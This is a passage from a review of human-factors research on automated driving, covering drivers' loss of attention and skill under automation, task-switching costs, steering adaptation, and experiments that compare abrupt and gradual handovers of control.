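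Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that an alarm has to detect rare faults because people cannot reliably watch for them, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

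### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how the amount of automation affects what people understand. Participants worked on a car navigation task, with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, available to help with the decisions. There were five conditions:

- The participant decided without help.
- The program recommended an option.
- The program acted if the participant agreed.
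- The program acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The program decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked under full automation took longest to make their next decision, and those who had worked by hand were quickest. The three groups with intermediate levels of automation fell in between.

Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Participants with more automation perceived the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. Workload did not differ clearly between the groups. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, in which people think less about information because they don't have to use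 it to make a decision.

This was a decision task that involved no steering, so it provides little evidence about how fast a driver can brake. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a task in which the situation kept changing. Participants recovered less well from an automation failure if they had played no part in carrying out the actions beforehand.

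### In, on and out of the loop

Driving researchers adopted the phrase "out of the loop" without agreeing on what it meant. Some applied it to any driver whose hands were off the wheel, and others only to drivers who had stopped paying attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, a group from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, proposed definitions based on control and monitoring. A driver who controls the car and monitors the driving situation is in the loop. A driver who monitors without controlling the car is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even while steering.

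Monitoring here means watching the road and understanding how the situation will develop. Level 2 automation requires the driver to stay on the loop, while Level 3 allows the driver to leave it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues treat being in, on and out of the loop as points on a continuum. For example, a driver who can feel the automation's steering forces through the wheel is still partly in the loop.

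They also divide driving into control loops that run at different speeds. Steering and braking take fractions of a second to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. So a driver who decides to leave at the next exit is thinking about the route but may know nothing about the lorry alongside. This supports Maggi and colleagues' objection that drivers who start a transition themselves are not necessarily ready for it.

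Researchers have defined being out of the loop more clearly than they have shown what it does to drivers. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people often claimed, without concrete evidence, that automation impairs drivers' ability to respond in time. Their list of likely effects, which includes overtrust and failure to check mirrors, draws mainly on aviation. They also reported that drivers look at the road less as automation increases. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still describe earlier findings on Level 2 driving as mixed. For example, some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

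### Better routine performance, worse recovery

More automation usually improves results while it works, but it may also make people worse at the task when it stops. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested for this pattern by combining 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They call it the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

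Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis uses rankings. For each experiment it ranks the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and then measures how well the rankings agree using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N\,(N - T)}}$$

*N* is the number of pairs of conditions. *C* counts the pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, *D* counts those in which it scored lower, and *T* counts ties, where the difference was not statistically significant. Endsley and Kiris had five conditions, so *N* is 10. The three intermediate conditions tied with one another, so *T* is 3. In the other seven pairs, people recovered worse after more automation, so *C* is 0 and *D* is 7. This gives −7/√70, or −0.84.

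| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The results weakly support the trade-off. The result for situation awareness is barely statistically significant, and the result for workload just misses significance. Tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation rises, not how far it falls. An average of −0.34 could reflect a delay of half a second or of ten seconds, so the meta-analysis does not measure how much worse people perform.

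Onnasch and colleagues found a much steeper trade-off when automation moved from informing people to choosing actions for them. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but the study-by-study results show that only two of the six measured that performance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and reported one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

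The boundary is plausible because it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it needs more evidence. If it is real, a blind-spot warning is on the safer side, and every system that steers and brakes for the driver is on the other. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern. They found no intermediate degree of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks.

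### Do experts lose as much?

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts in a realistic simulation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room, with different degrees of automated support. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and they handled failures no worse.

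Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the support system never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the computer kept helping the crew deal with it. They also criticise the measure of awareness because it asked operators which readings were important. An expert might know that without knowing what those readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

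The point about the valve is the most persuasive, and sudden changes in driving can be divided in the same way. A valve that sticks while the support system works is like a lorry shedding its load in front of a car whose automation still works. A support system that stops working is like a car whose radar fails. The nuclear experiment is therefore some evidence that people do not suffer from extra automation if it stays on through the emergency, but it provides very little evidence about drivers whose automation suddenly leaves them in control.

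Researchers still disagree about whether laboratory findings on automation apply to complex systems. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform with complex systems, because these differ in kind from simple ones. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert operators with three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and say that their results confirm some of the laboratory findings. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question unresolved for complex work.

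Drivers fall between these groups. Most have years of practice, unlike a student learning a laboratory task, but they don't have the procedures, colleagues and regular retraining of a nuclear crew. They may not be as well protected as the crews in the simulator.

### Planned periods of manual control

If people lose readiness because they are not doing the task, one remedy is to have them do it periodically during normal operation. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Simple simulators can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Because people cannot practice for faults that no one has foreseen, Bainbridge recommended training them for extreme situations by teaching general strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

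*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a short period of manual control in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation ran the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. All participants noticed few of the failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation.

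Everyone in one group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so, and a third group kept the automation on throughout. Once the automation was back on, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before. Ten minutes of manual control therefore improved monitoring afterwards, when up to 40 minutes of the 90-minute experiment remained.

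The result matters most for Level 2 driving, where the person is supposed to notice failures. It is weaker evidence for Level 3, because the experiment tested whether people detected a failure, not how well they took control afterwards. Ninety minutes was also too short to show whether manual periods preserve skill over months. The manual period may have refreshed participants' understanding of the engines, or it may just have interrupted a boring task, in which case another kind of break could work equally well. Hilburn reviewed the idea of moving tasks back and forth between person and machine and found preliminary evidence that it preserves monitoring and manual skill, most of it from control and monitoring tasks.

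Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers' gaze was steadier when automation switched off on a regular schedule, but this is only indirect evidence on whether regular manual driving helps people handle an unexpected takeover. All of the drivers had manual periods, so the result does not show that manual driving itself helps. A direct test would compare how drivers with regular manual periods and drivers with none handle the same unexpected takeover.

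Ten minutes of manual driving in every 90 would cover about 17 km at 100 km/h. That might be acceptable in a Level 2 car, but it would interrupt the film or work that people buy Level 3 for. Each manual period also adds two transitions, one to manual driving and one back to automation. Many drivers already get some practice because their automation works only on motorways and they drive the rest of the way themselves. Systems that cover the whole journey remove this practice. Even when drivers still get it, driving home through quiet streets does little to prepare them for swerving around a stopped car at 100 km/h.

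A designer could instead leave the person with part of the task all the time. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a pilot experiment in which people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. One explanation is that a fully automated task stays in the person's workload as one more thing to watch. Bainbridge cites a case in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

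### Before the change and during it

These losses are a reason not to suspend assistance suddenly, especially after a long period of uninterrupted automation. A driver who was steering five minutes ago may well cope with an instant switch that would be dangerous after two hours of watching films. Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants depends on how quickly a failure develops. Operators can take over by hand if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant.

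Keeping assistance on avoids a sudden handover, but the person then goes longer without doing the task. If a car handles ninety-nine hazards by itself and hands over the hundredth, its driver will have had little practice for it. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects. If a tyre is losing air, a car that steers slightly left to compensate may keep running straight, and the driver may not notice the problem until the car can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends and to fail obviously.

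Reducing assistance in steps gives people time to regain attention and understanding. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues ask whether drivers can safely go from "out of the loop" to "in the loop" without first being "on the loop", which means watching the road while the car still drives. If they cannot, a gradual handover should begin with a few seconds of watching before the driver's share of the steering starts to rise. However, a handover lasting seconds will not restore skill that has declined over months, and a rule that gives control only to drivers who steer well might never give it to someone who is badly out of practice.

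Deciding how much automation to use in the hours before a change is separate from deciding what it should do when the change comes. A car could prompt its driver to steer for ten minutes on a quiet stretch of motorway, and still brake by itself when a lorry sheds its load an hour later.

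## What the switch itself costs

A handover cost is any loss of time, control, attention or safety that comes from moving a task between automation and a person. Ten minutes of manual driving in the middle of a motorway journey adds two handovers, and each causes some such loss even if the driver is awake, willing and in practice. Four kinds of handover cost matter most in driving.

| Cost | Example | How researchers can measure it |
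|---|---|---|
| Leaving the old activity | The driver finishes a text message before putting the phone down | Time from the request to the last look at the phone or the last touch |
| Picking up the new activity | The driver looks up and works out what the traffic is doing | Time from the first look at the road to the first control input |
| Steering errors | The driver turns too far and then corrects | Distance from the lane centre, number of steering reversals |
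| Mode mistakes | The driver lets go of the wheel, believing that the automation is steering | Asking drivers which mode is on, or counting actions that only suit another mode |

Takeover time includes the time to leave one activity and the time to pick up the other, but not steering errors or mode mistakes. Even the time to leave is hard to measure. In the master's thesis *An Integrative Model of Drivers’ Take-over Time in Semi-Automated Driving*, Praetorius points out that drivers may look at the road and then go back to the phone, so the first glance away doesn't show that they have finished with it. People also like to pause at a natural break, such as the end of a sentence, and an early request gives them time to reach one.

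### Task-switching and resumption lag

In a typical task-switching experiment, people alternate between two quick judgements, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than five. The switch cost is the extra time they take, or the extra errors they make, when the judgement changes instead of repeating. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, apply a theory by Rubinstein and colleagues that attributes the switch cost to two mental steps, shifting one's goal to the new task and activating its rules. People must also recognise a signal, choose a response and move, whether or not the task has changed. A driver can shift goals before seeing the road, which is one reason an early warning might help.

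Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, put switch costs in these experiments in the tens of milliseconds. They prefer to study longer tasks using the resumption lag, which is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action in the original task. They asked 96 students to plan missions for simulated tanks with limited fuel and ammunition. A computer interrupted the students with 30 to 45 seconds of classifying objects on a radar screen. The students' resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. A car at 100 km/h travels 53 m in the extra 1.9 seconds.

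The students got a warning of two, four, six or eight seconds before each interruption. For half of them the planning screen stayed visible during the warning, and for the others it went blank. The resumption lag was clearly shorter with the screen visible only when the warning lasted eight seconds, and the effect just missed statistical significance when Altmann and Trafton pooled all four warning times. The result fits their theory that memory of a goal fades during an interruption and that people use the warning to set up a reminder. For a driver, the equivalent moment comes before switching on the automation, when there is time to note the next exit.

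Longer interruptions often make resuming harder. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume a task after longer or more difficult interruptions, for interruptions lasting up to a minute. But the experiment in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found no significant effect of length, and delays of only about half a second.

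Driving also differs from most of these tasks because the road changes while the driver is away. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* notes that a good working memory helps people resume a task that has stayed the same, but may not help if the task has changed. For a driver who has just watched an hour-long film, remembering where the other cars were is useless. The laboratory results show that alert people can need seconds to resume a task, but not how many seconds a driver would need.

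### Hands, eyes and mind

Shi and Bengler conducted a meta-analysis of which features of an activity delay a takeover at Level 3. They report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average takeover times divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts *d* into seconds using the standard deviation of 1.44 seconds from Körber and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. The conversion is only illustrative, because the standard deviation varies between experiments.

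| Comparison | Studies | *d* | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task instead of monitoring the automation | 12 | 0.663 | 0.95 s |
| Having to put something away | 11 | 0.625 | 0.90 s |
| Visual task instead of a non-visual one | 9 | 0.326 | 0.47 s |
| Task that is mentally less like driving | 22 | 0.096 | 0.14 s |

These delays overlap, so a designer can't add them up. Somebody reading a book, for instance, is doing an active, visual task and also has to put the book away.

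The mental effect is very small, but it reflects a task's similarity to driving, not its difficulty. Shi and Bengler coded each activity by which of five mental resources it used, including visual processing, spatial processing and inner speech. Tetris matches driving on all five, while listening to music differs on four but leaves the eyes free to watch the road. The effects of similarity and free eyes can therefore offset each other, which may partly explain why similarity matters so little.

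Experiments on how a task's mental difficulty affects response speed have produced conflicting results. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, reviews one in which drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. In another, drivers who alphabetized the letters of words tended to respond more slowly than those who copied text. A demanding task may absorb attention, but it may also keep a bored person alert.

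The evidence on hands and posture is clearer. In a road test that Jarosch and colleagues describe, people who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds to take over, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those facing forwards. The required manoeuvre matters too. Drivers with their hands in a bag of shapes were about 0.7 seconds later than others when they had to change lanes, but no later when they had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle, because their feet were free to brake.

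Shi and Bengler analysed only takeover time, so they warn against drawing conclusions about takeover quality from their results. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues reviewed, watching a video or reading news did not significantly delay the takeover, but it made the steering afterwards worse.

### When the car responds differently

A driver can put everything down, look up in time and still steer badly, because the same movement of the wheel may now have a different effect. A car's response depends on its speed. For a car that neither understeers nor oversteers, the relation in a steady turn is

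$$\frac{r}{\delta} = \frac{v}{N L}$$

where *r* is how fast the car rotates, *δ* is the steering wheel angle, *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the axles. *N* is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the response. People driving by hand adjust as they accelerate, but people who hand over control at 30 km/h and take it back at 100 km/h have had no such practice.

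Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated this change in a real car by altering the steering ratio without changing the speed. Russell's doctoral thesis, *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (2015), describes in detail what appears to be the same test. Ten people drove down a lane between traffic cones at 8 m/s (29 km/h). A light then signalled them to change lanes to the left or right. The car controlled its own speed during the manoeuvre, and afterwards it steered itself back to the start while the driver worked the pedals.

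The drivers did this four times with an ordinary steering ratio of 15:1, ten times at 2:1, and six more times at 15:1. Turning the test car's steering wheel by 10° rotates the car at about 1.9° per second at 15:1 and at 14.5° per second at 2:1. The difference is about the same as between driving at 9 mph and at 67 mph.

Russell measured how often the drivers reversed the steering wheel, how fast they turned it, how soon after the light their steering peaked, and how jerkily the car rotated. All four measures changed sharply on the first run with the sensitive steering, then moved back towards normal. By the tenth run, none differed significantly from the last ordinary run before the change. When the ordinary ratio returned, the drivers' steering peaked too late at first because they were still steering as they had learned to with the sensitive ratio.

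Ten runs involved about 140 seconds of steering. *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) puts the adjustment period in Russell and colleagues' experiment at one to two minutes. That counts only time spent steering, since each run took about three minutes including the return to the start. The figure is also approximate, because with ten drivers a difference too small to reach significance could have remained, and two of the averages had not quite returned to their old level.

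According to Stanford University's account of the research (Kubota, 2016), all 22 drivers in the 2016 experiments were warned about the change and could try out the steering on the straight. Those with the altered steering ratio still wobbled the wheel, although nobody missed the turn. They were driving slowly on an empty course, and the same wobble at 100 km/h beside a lorry would be more dangerous. But few real handovers would involve such an extreme change, and a driver who gives up and resumes control at the same speed on a dry road may have nothing to relearn.

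Drivers coped much better when the wheel became heavier to turn but the car still responded the same way to the wheel's angle. Russell and colleagues found that drivers needed no time to adjust to this change. Russell suggests that they stiffened their arms, and concludes that people steer by the wheel's angle and not by its resistance. This supports Abbink and colleagues' preference for haptic shared control over blending the driver's and the automation's inputs in a computer, because blending changes how the car responds to the wheel during a transfer.

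Drivers might avoid the problem if they could adjust just by watching the road while the car steers. Mole and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where 20 people went round bends, first with the car steering for 10 to 12 seconds and then by hand. The texture of the ground sometimes moved 50% too fast or too slow, although the car's real speed never changed. People steered too far into the bend or not far enough when this false motion was present during manual steering, but made no such error when it had been present only while the car steered.

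This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it suggests that the drivers had not adjusted to the apparent speed while the car was steering. If so, they would also fail to adjust to a real change. Mole and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers could instead have adjusted twice, the second time almost instantly, but consider this unlikely because steering errors from false motion usually build up over a few seconds. The automated periods were very short, so the experiment can't rule out that people adjust over several minutes of watching.

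### When steering guidance ends

Haptic guidance has a cost of its own, because the driver can come to rely on its force. A simulator experiment with 32 people compared guidance that was always on with guidance that began only when the car was about to stray. Each person drove the same empty, single-lane road five times at an automatically controlled 100 km/h:

- with no guidance
- with guidance only when the car's predicted position was more than 0.5 m from the lane centre
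- with guidance that started at 0.5 m and continued until the car was within 0.1 m of the centre
- with continuous guidance
- with continuous guidance twice as strong

Continuous guidance kept cars closest to the lane centre while it worked. About six and a half minutes into each drive, all guidance stopped without warning, 1.5 seconds before a bend. The table shows each driver's greatest distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, in that bend and in an identical one near the start of the drive.

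| Type of guidance | Early bend, guidance on | Later bend, guidance just ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside 0.5 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside 0.5 m, then back to 0.1 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers with the strongest guidance strayed least in the early bend but most after the guidance stopped. Their average error was then significantly larger than that of unassisted drivers, though the effect soon faded. Guidance limited to the edges of the lane left no clear aftereffect, because those drivers had been steering for themselves nearly all the time.

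Drivers who had been pushing against continuous guidance tended to drift towards the inside of the bend when it stopped, as somebody leaning on a door might stumble when it opens. Disagreement between driver and system can make this worse. A driver trying to leave the lane while the system steers to stay in it may swerve if the guidance suddenly stops.

The experimenters argued that these aftereffects are less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They cited how long a car would take to cross the lane line if it continued on its course. The shortest time averaged 3.7 seconds after strong guidance ended, while unassisted drivers had reached 2.4 seconds earlier in the drive. But the first figure is the minimum in a single bend, and the second is the minimum over more than six minutes of driving. In the bend itself, unassisted drivers' shortest time averaged 5.2 seconds. Strong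 guidance may still be safer over a whole journey, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

Guidance given only at the lane edges avoids the steering disruption associated with continuous guidance, but drivers are less likely to notice when it shuts down. The simpler version was active for only 2.8% of the driving time, and most drivers did not notice when it stopped, whereas they usually noticed the loss of continuous guidance. A driver who still expects a push at the edge of the lane has made a mode mistake, which may show up only when the car next drifts. A clear signal that assistance has ended would help with mode mistakes, but drivers would still have to readjust their steering.

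### Many short switches or one long one

Repeated practice makes each switch faster. In *The Effect of Frequent Versus Infrequent Interruptions on Primary Task Resumption*, Monk asked 24 students to program a simulated video recorder and interrupted them with a five-second tracking task. Students interrupted every ten seconds took 1.6 seconds on average to resume, compared with 2.1 seconds for those interrupted every 30 seconds. The more frequently interrupted students may have kept rehearsing what to do next, which was easy because the interruptions were predictable and undemanding.

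Being ready for interruptions can also slow people down when none occur. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), people judged five properties of a digit in a fixed order. The two most extreme groups had 24 and 214 interruptions. The frequently interrupted group resumed faster (1.68 against 2.34 seconds) and lost their place less often (4% against 13.7%), but they took longer over each uninterrupted step (1.46 against 1.05 seconds). Radović and colleagues think this group had changed strategy to prepare for interruptions.

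Each interruption did less harm when interruptions were frequent, but the total harm was greater. At those error rates, 24 interruptions would make people lose their place about three times, and 214 would do so about nine times. In other studies that Radović and colleagues review, frequent interruptions also made people slower or less accurate on the task as a whole.

Nor do longer interruptions cost proportionally more in these tasks. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 3.65 seconds to resume after a long interruption and 2.0 seconds after a short one, so even two short interruptions would cost more than one long one. The general point follows from a simple formula. Suppose the automation drives for a total time *T*, split into *n* equal stretches, and that resuming control costs a fixed amount *a* plus *b* for each minute away. The total cost is

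$$n\left(a + b\,\frac{T}{n}\right) = na + bT$$

Splitting the time away into shorter periods leaves *bT* unchanged and adds another *a* for each extra switch. Frequent switching can help only if the penalty for resuming grows more than proportionally with the time away.

Adding up seconds of delay, as the laboratory studies allow, could give the wrong answer about driving safety. Ten delays of two seconds are harmless if the driver has ten seconds each time, but one delay of 20 seconds could cause a crash. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep during the second hour is in far more than twice as much danger as one who is a little inattentive during the first. Frequent switching also gives people more chances to forget which mode is on.

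A test of regular manual periods could also settle much of this, if everyone had the same amounts of automated and manual driving and only the number of switches varied. Some drivers might have one hour of automation, and others six ten-minute periods with manual driving in between. The experimenters would have to count late responses, steering errors and mode mistakes at every switch, as well as any loss of performance between switches. Some switches should come at irregular times, since people can prepare for predictable ones. Because serious errors are rare, the experimenters would also need to check the result against records from cars on the road, sorted by how long the automation had been driving and how often the driver had already taken over on that trip.

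## Gradual and abrupt handovers compared in experiments

If a driver's steering suffers when assistance ends suddenly, an obvious remedy is to fade the assistance out. Several groups have tested this with human drivers, in handovers that the automation starts. Their results depend partly on which kind of abrupt handover they used as the comparison.

In the harsher kind of abrupt handover, the automation switches off as the takeover request sounds, and nobody steers until the driver reacts. In the milder kind, the usual form of traded control, the automation keeps steering until the driver's first input and then switches off at once. Van Dintel reports that Kondo, Wada and Sonoda compared both with a gradual handover, in which the automation's steering force declined linearly once the driver began to steer. The gradual handover kept cars steadier in their lane than switching off at the request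 did, but it was not significantly better than switching off at the first input.

A car at 100 km/h travels 56 m in two seconds, so almost any design should do better than one that leaves the wheel unattended for that long. Only the milder version is a fair test. Lv and colleagues cite another experiment in which shared control did better than an immediate shutdown, but that result may also be partly due to a weak comparison condition.

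### Losing the steering force in a bend

The physical argument for a gradual handover is strongest in a bend. The tyres push the steering wheel back towards straight ahead, and the automation's motor pushes the other way to hold the angle. Sonoda, Wada and Okada (2021) explain in *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* that suddenly removing the motor's torque upsets this balance, even when the driver is ready to take over.

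If the wheel returned to the centre immediately, the car would carry straight on. Its distance from the intended path after *t* seconds would be about

$$d = \frac{v^2 t^2}{2R}$$

where *v* is the speed and *R* the radius of the bend. At 100 km/h and a radius of 500 m, that is 0.77 m after one second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it would reach the line in just over a second. A driver holding the wheel will normally catch it before then, but has to supply the right force without having had time to feel how much the bend needs.

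Wada (2020) describes a "shared authority mode" that avoids a sudden loss of automated steering. Once the driver accepts the takeover request by pressing a button, or a set time passes, the automation reduces its steering force enough for both to steer at once. When the system detects that the driver intends to take over, it reduces the force further in response to the driver's steering, until the driver has full control.

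In simulator experiments by Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), reported in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, handing over control through a shared authority mode greatly reduced the erratic steering-wheel movements that otherwise occurred at the transfer. They note that such movements can occur even when drivers are concentrating on the road. Sonoda and colleagues then tested a shared-control transfer in a bend and again found that both the steering and the car's motion were steadier than without sharing. According to Wada, the method barely changed drivers' steering workload.

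This is fairly good evidence for a gradual handover when the driver only has to keep following the road. Van Dintel objected that earlier studies of haptic handovers had mostly covered calm situations, with no obstacle to avoid, and designed an experiment to fill that gap.

### A stopped car and a four-second lane change

Thirty people played Angry Birds on a touchscreen in a moving simulator while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Every 90 to 120 seconds, a stationary car appeared ahead in their lane. A beep and a flashing icon signalled that they had five or seven seconds to take over. Each person did ten takeovers with traded control and ten with haptic shared control, for a total of 600.

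The driver's first input ended all assistance under traded control, while under shared control it triggered the drop to cooperative steering described earlier, in a single step rather than a fade to zero. The participants had practised both methods and knew that they had to pass the obstacle on the left. The experiment therefore tested how well they carried out a manoeuvre, but hardly tested whether they could choose one.

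Reaction times barely differed between shared and traded control. When drivers had five seconds, they made their first input after 1.98 seconds on average with shared control and 2.07 with traded control. When they had seven seconds, the averages were 2.69 and 2.55. This is unsurprising, since the two methods were identical up to that first input.

After it, shared control did better on several measures. The car was on a path clear of the obstacle sooner, had a lower peak sideways acceleration and held a steadier course. In a conference paper on the experiment, *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) add that drivers with shared control turned the wheel more slowly. But these drivers passed closer to the stopped car with both time budgets.

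Van Dintel attributes the smaller gap mainly to the guidance's fixed four-second lane change, for which drivers with a five-second budget had only about three seconds left. To see the effect, suppose the guided path follows a smooth cosine curve across a lane of width *W*:

$$y(t) = \frac{W}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{4}\right)$$

With *W* = 3.5 m, the car has moved 3.0 m sideways after three seconds. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and started in the middle of the lane, the gap between them is 1.2 m, compared with 1.7 m once the lane change is complete. If triggering the guided lane change took half a second of steering, the gap would shrink to 0.6 m.

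The same curve explains why driver and motor pushed against each other. The sideways acceleration that a lane change needs is proportional to 1/*T*², where *T* is its duration. If the guidance takes four seconds and the driver wants to take three, the driver must steer (4/3)², or about 1.8, times as hard as the guidance does. The motor corrects this difference by pulling against the driver, towards the gentler path, even though both are heading for the left lane.

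Van Dintel measured this opposing torque and found significantly more of it when drivers had five seconds than when they had seven. In the urgent takeovers, drivers also reversed the steering wheel more often with shared control than with traded control, but in the less urgent ones they reversed it less often with shared control. The measurement probably misses some of the conflict because it starts only when the controller recognises a lane change. Until then, the guidance was still holding the old lane, where the stopped car was.

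The fixed duration does not fully explain the smaller gap. With seven seconds, drivers had 4.3 seconds left after their first input, enough for the guided change to finish, but the gap was still smaller than with traded control. Some unassisted drivers went past the middle of the new lane to leave extra room, but the guidance would have pulled them back towards it.

The gain in steadiness also doesn't show that drivers recovered their own steering any faster. Van Dintel measured steadiness against each driver's own average path instead of the lane centre. Guidance that sends every lane change along the same four-second curve will almost automatically make a driver's paths more alike, which is useful if the curve is a good one.

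A logging error complicates the comparison further. In 45 of the 150 traded-control takeovers that should have had seven seconds, the request came two seconds late, so the driver had only five. Van Dintel analysed these as five-second takeovers. The drivers had done nothing during the two-second delay, which suggests they were absorbed in the game. The error affected only traded control, so the two methods no longer had equal numbers of urgent and less urgent takeovers, and small differences between them deserve some caution.

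Four of the five collisions happened with traded control and one with shared control. If the methods were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Van Dintel replaced each collision with the average of that driver's other takeovers before analysing the remaining measures, so those measures leave out the worst outcomes, most of which happened with traded control. Participants had no clear preference and rated both systems as useful and satisfying.

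### Help that stays on after the request

Guidance can help much more when the system already has a path around the obstacle. Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, had boxes fall onto a simulated motorway 100 m ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h, which gave the 23 participants 4.5 seconds to react. Each participant took over with and without a motor that turned the steering wheel towards a path around the boxes, after one of four activities on or beside a hand-held phone.

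| Activity before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Visual: naming the colours in which words appeared | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Manual: finding screws in a bag of balls | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Both: typing a text backwards | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Guidance cut collisions from 68 to 28 out of 92, and the drop was significant for each of the three distracting activities. Drivers with no distracting activity reacted quickly and tended to override the motor, so guidance helped them less.

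Many people crashed without guidance even though their first steering input came, on average, after 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, with at least three seconds to spare. They seem to have steered badly rather than late, possibly because they had driven only one practice lap and had never used an automated car. The motor may explain why reactions after the visual task appeared faster with guidance, at 1.09 seconds instead of 1.36. Reaction time was measured until the wheel had turned by 2°, and the motor could turn it that far by itself.

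This experiment compared assistance that stayed on with no assistance, and did not test a fade. It is strong evidence for helping a distracted driver along a path that is known to be right, but it is also an argument for not handing over at all. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on emergency steering in which avoidance improved as the system was given more authority and was best when the driver had no authority, although drivers found high system authority less comfortable.

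Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested shared braking as well as shared steering in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. In a simulator, 32 people watched the automation follow another car through misty city traffic at 30 to 50 km/h. The automation then issued a takeover request, and the car in front braked at 9.8 m/s², either one second after the request (the "ordinary" version) or at the same moment (the "urgent" version).

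Afterwards, participants either drove alone or had half the control. The other half came from a recording of an experienced driver on the same route, matched to the car's current position. The share stayed at 50% throughout, so this experiment also compared partial help with none.

With shared control, the smallest time to collision was significantly longer in both versions. Two other measures, based on how long and how far the time to collision stayed below a danger threshold, did not improve significantly. In the urgent version, these two measures varied more with shared control, and several drivers crashed.

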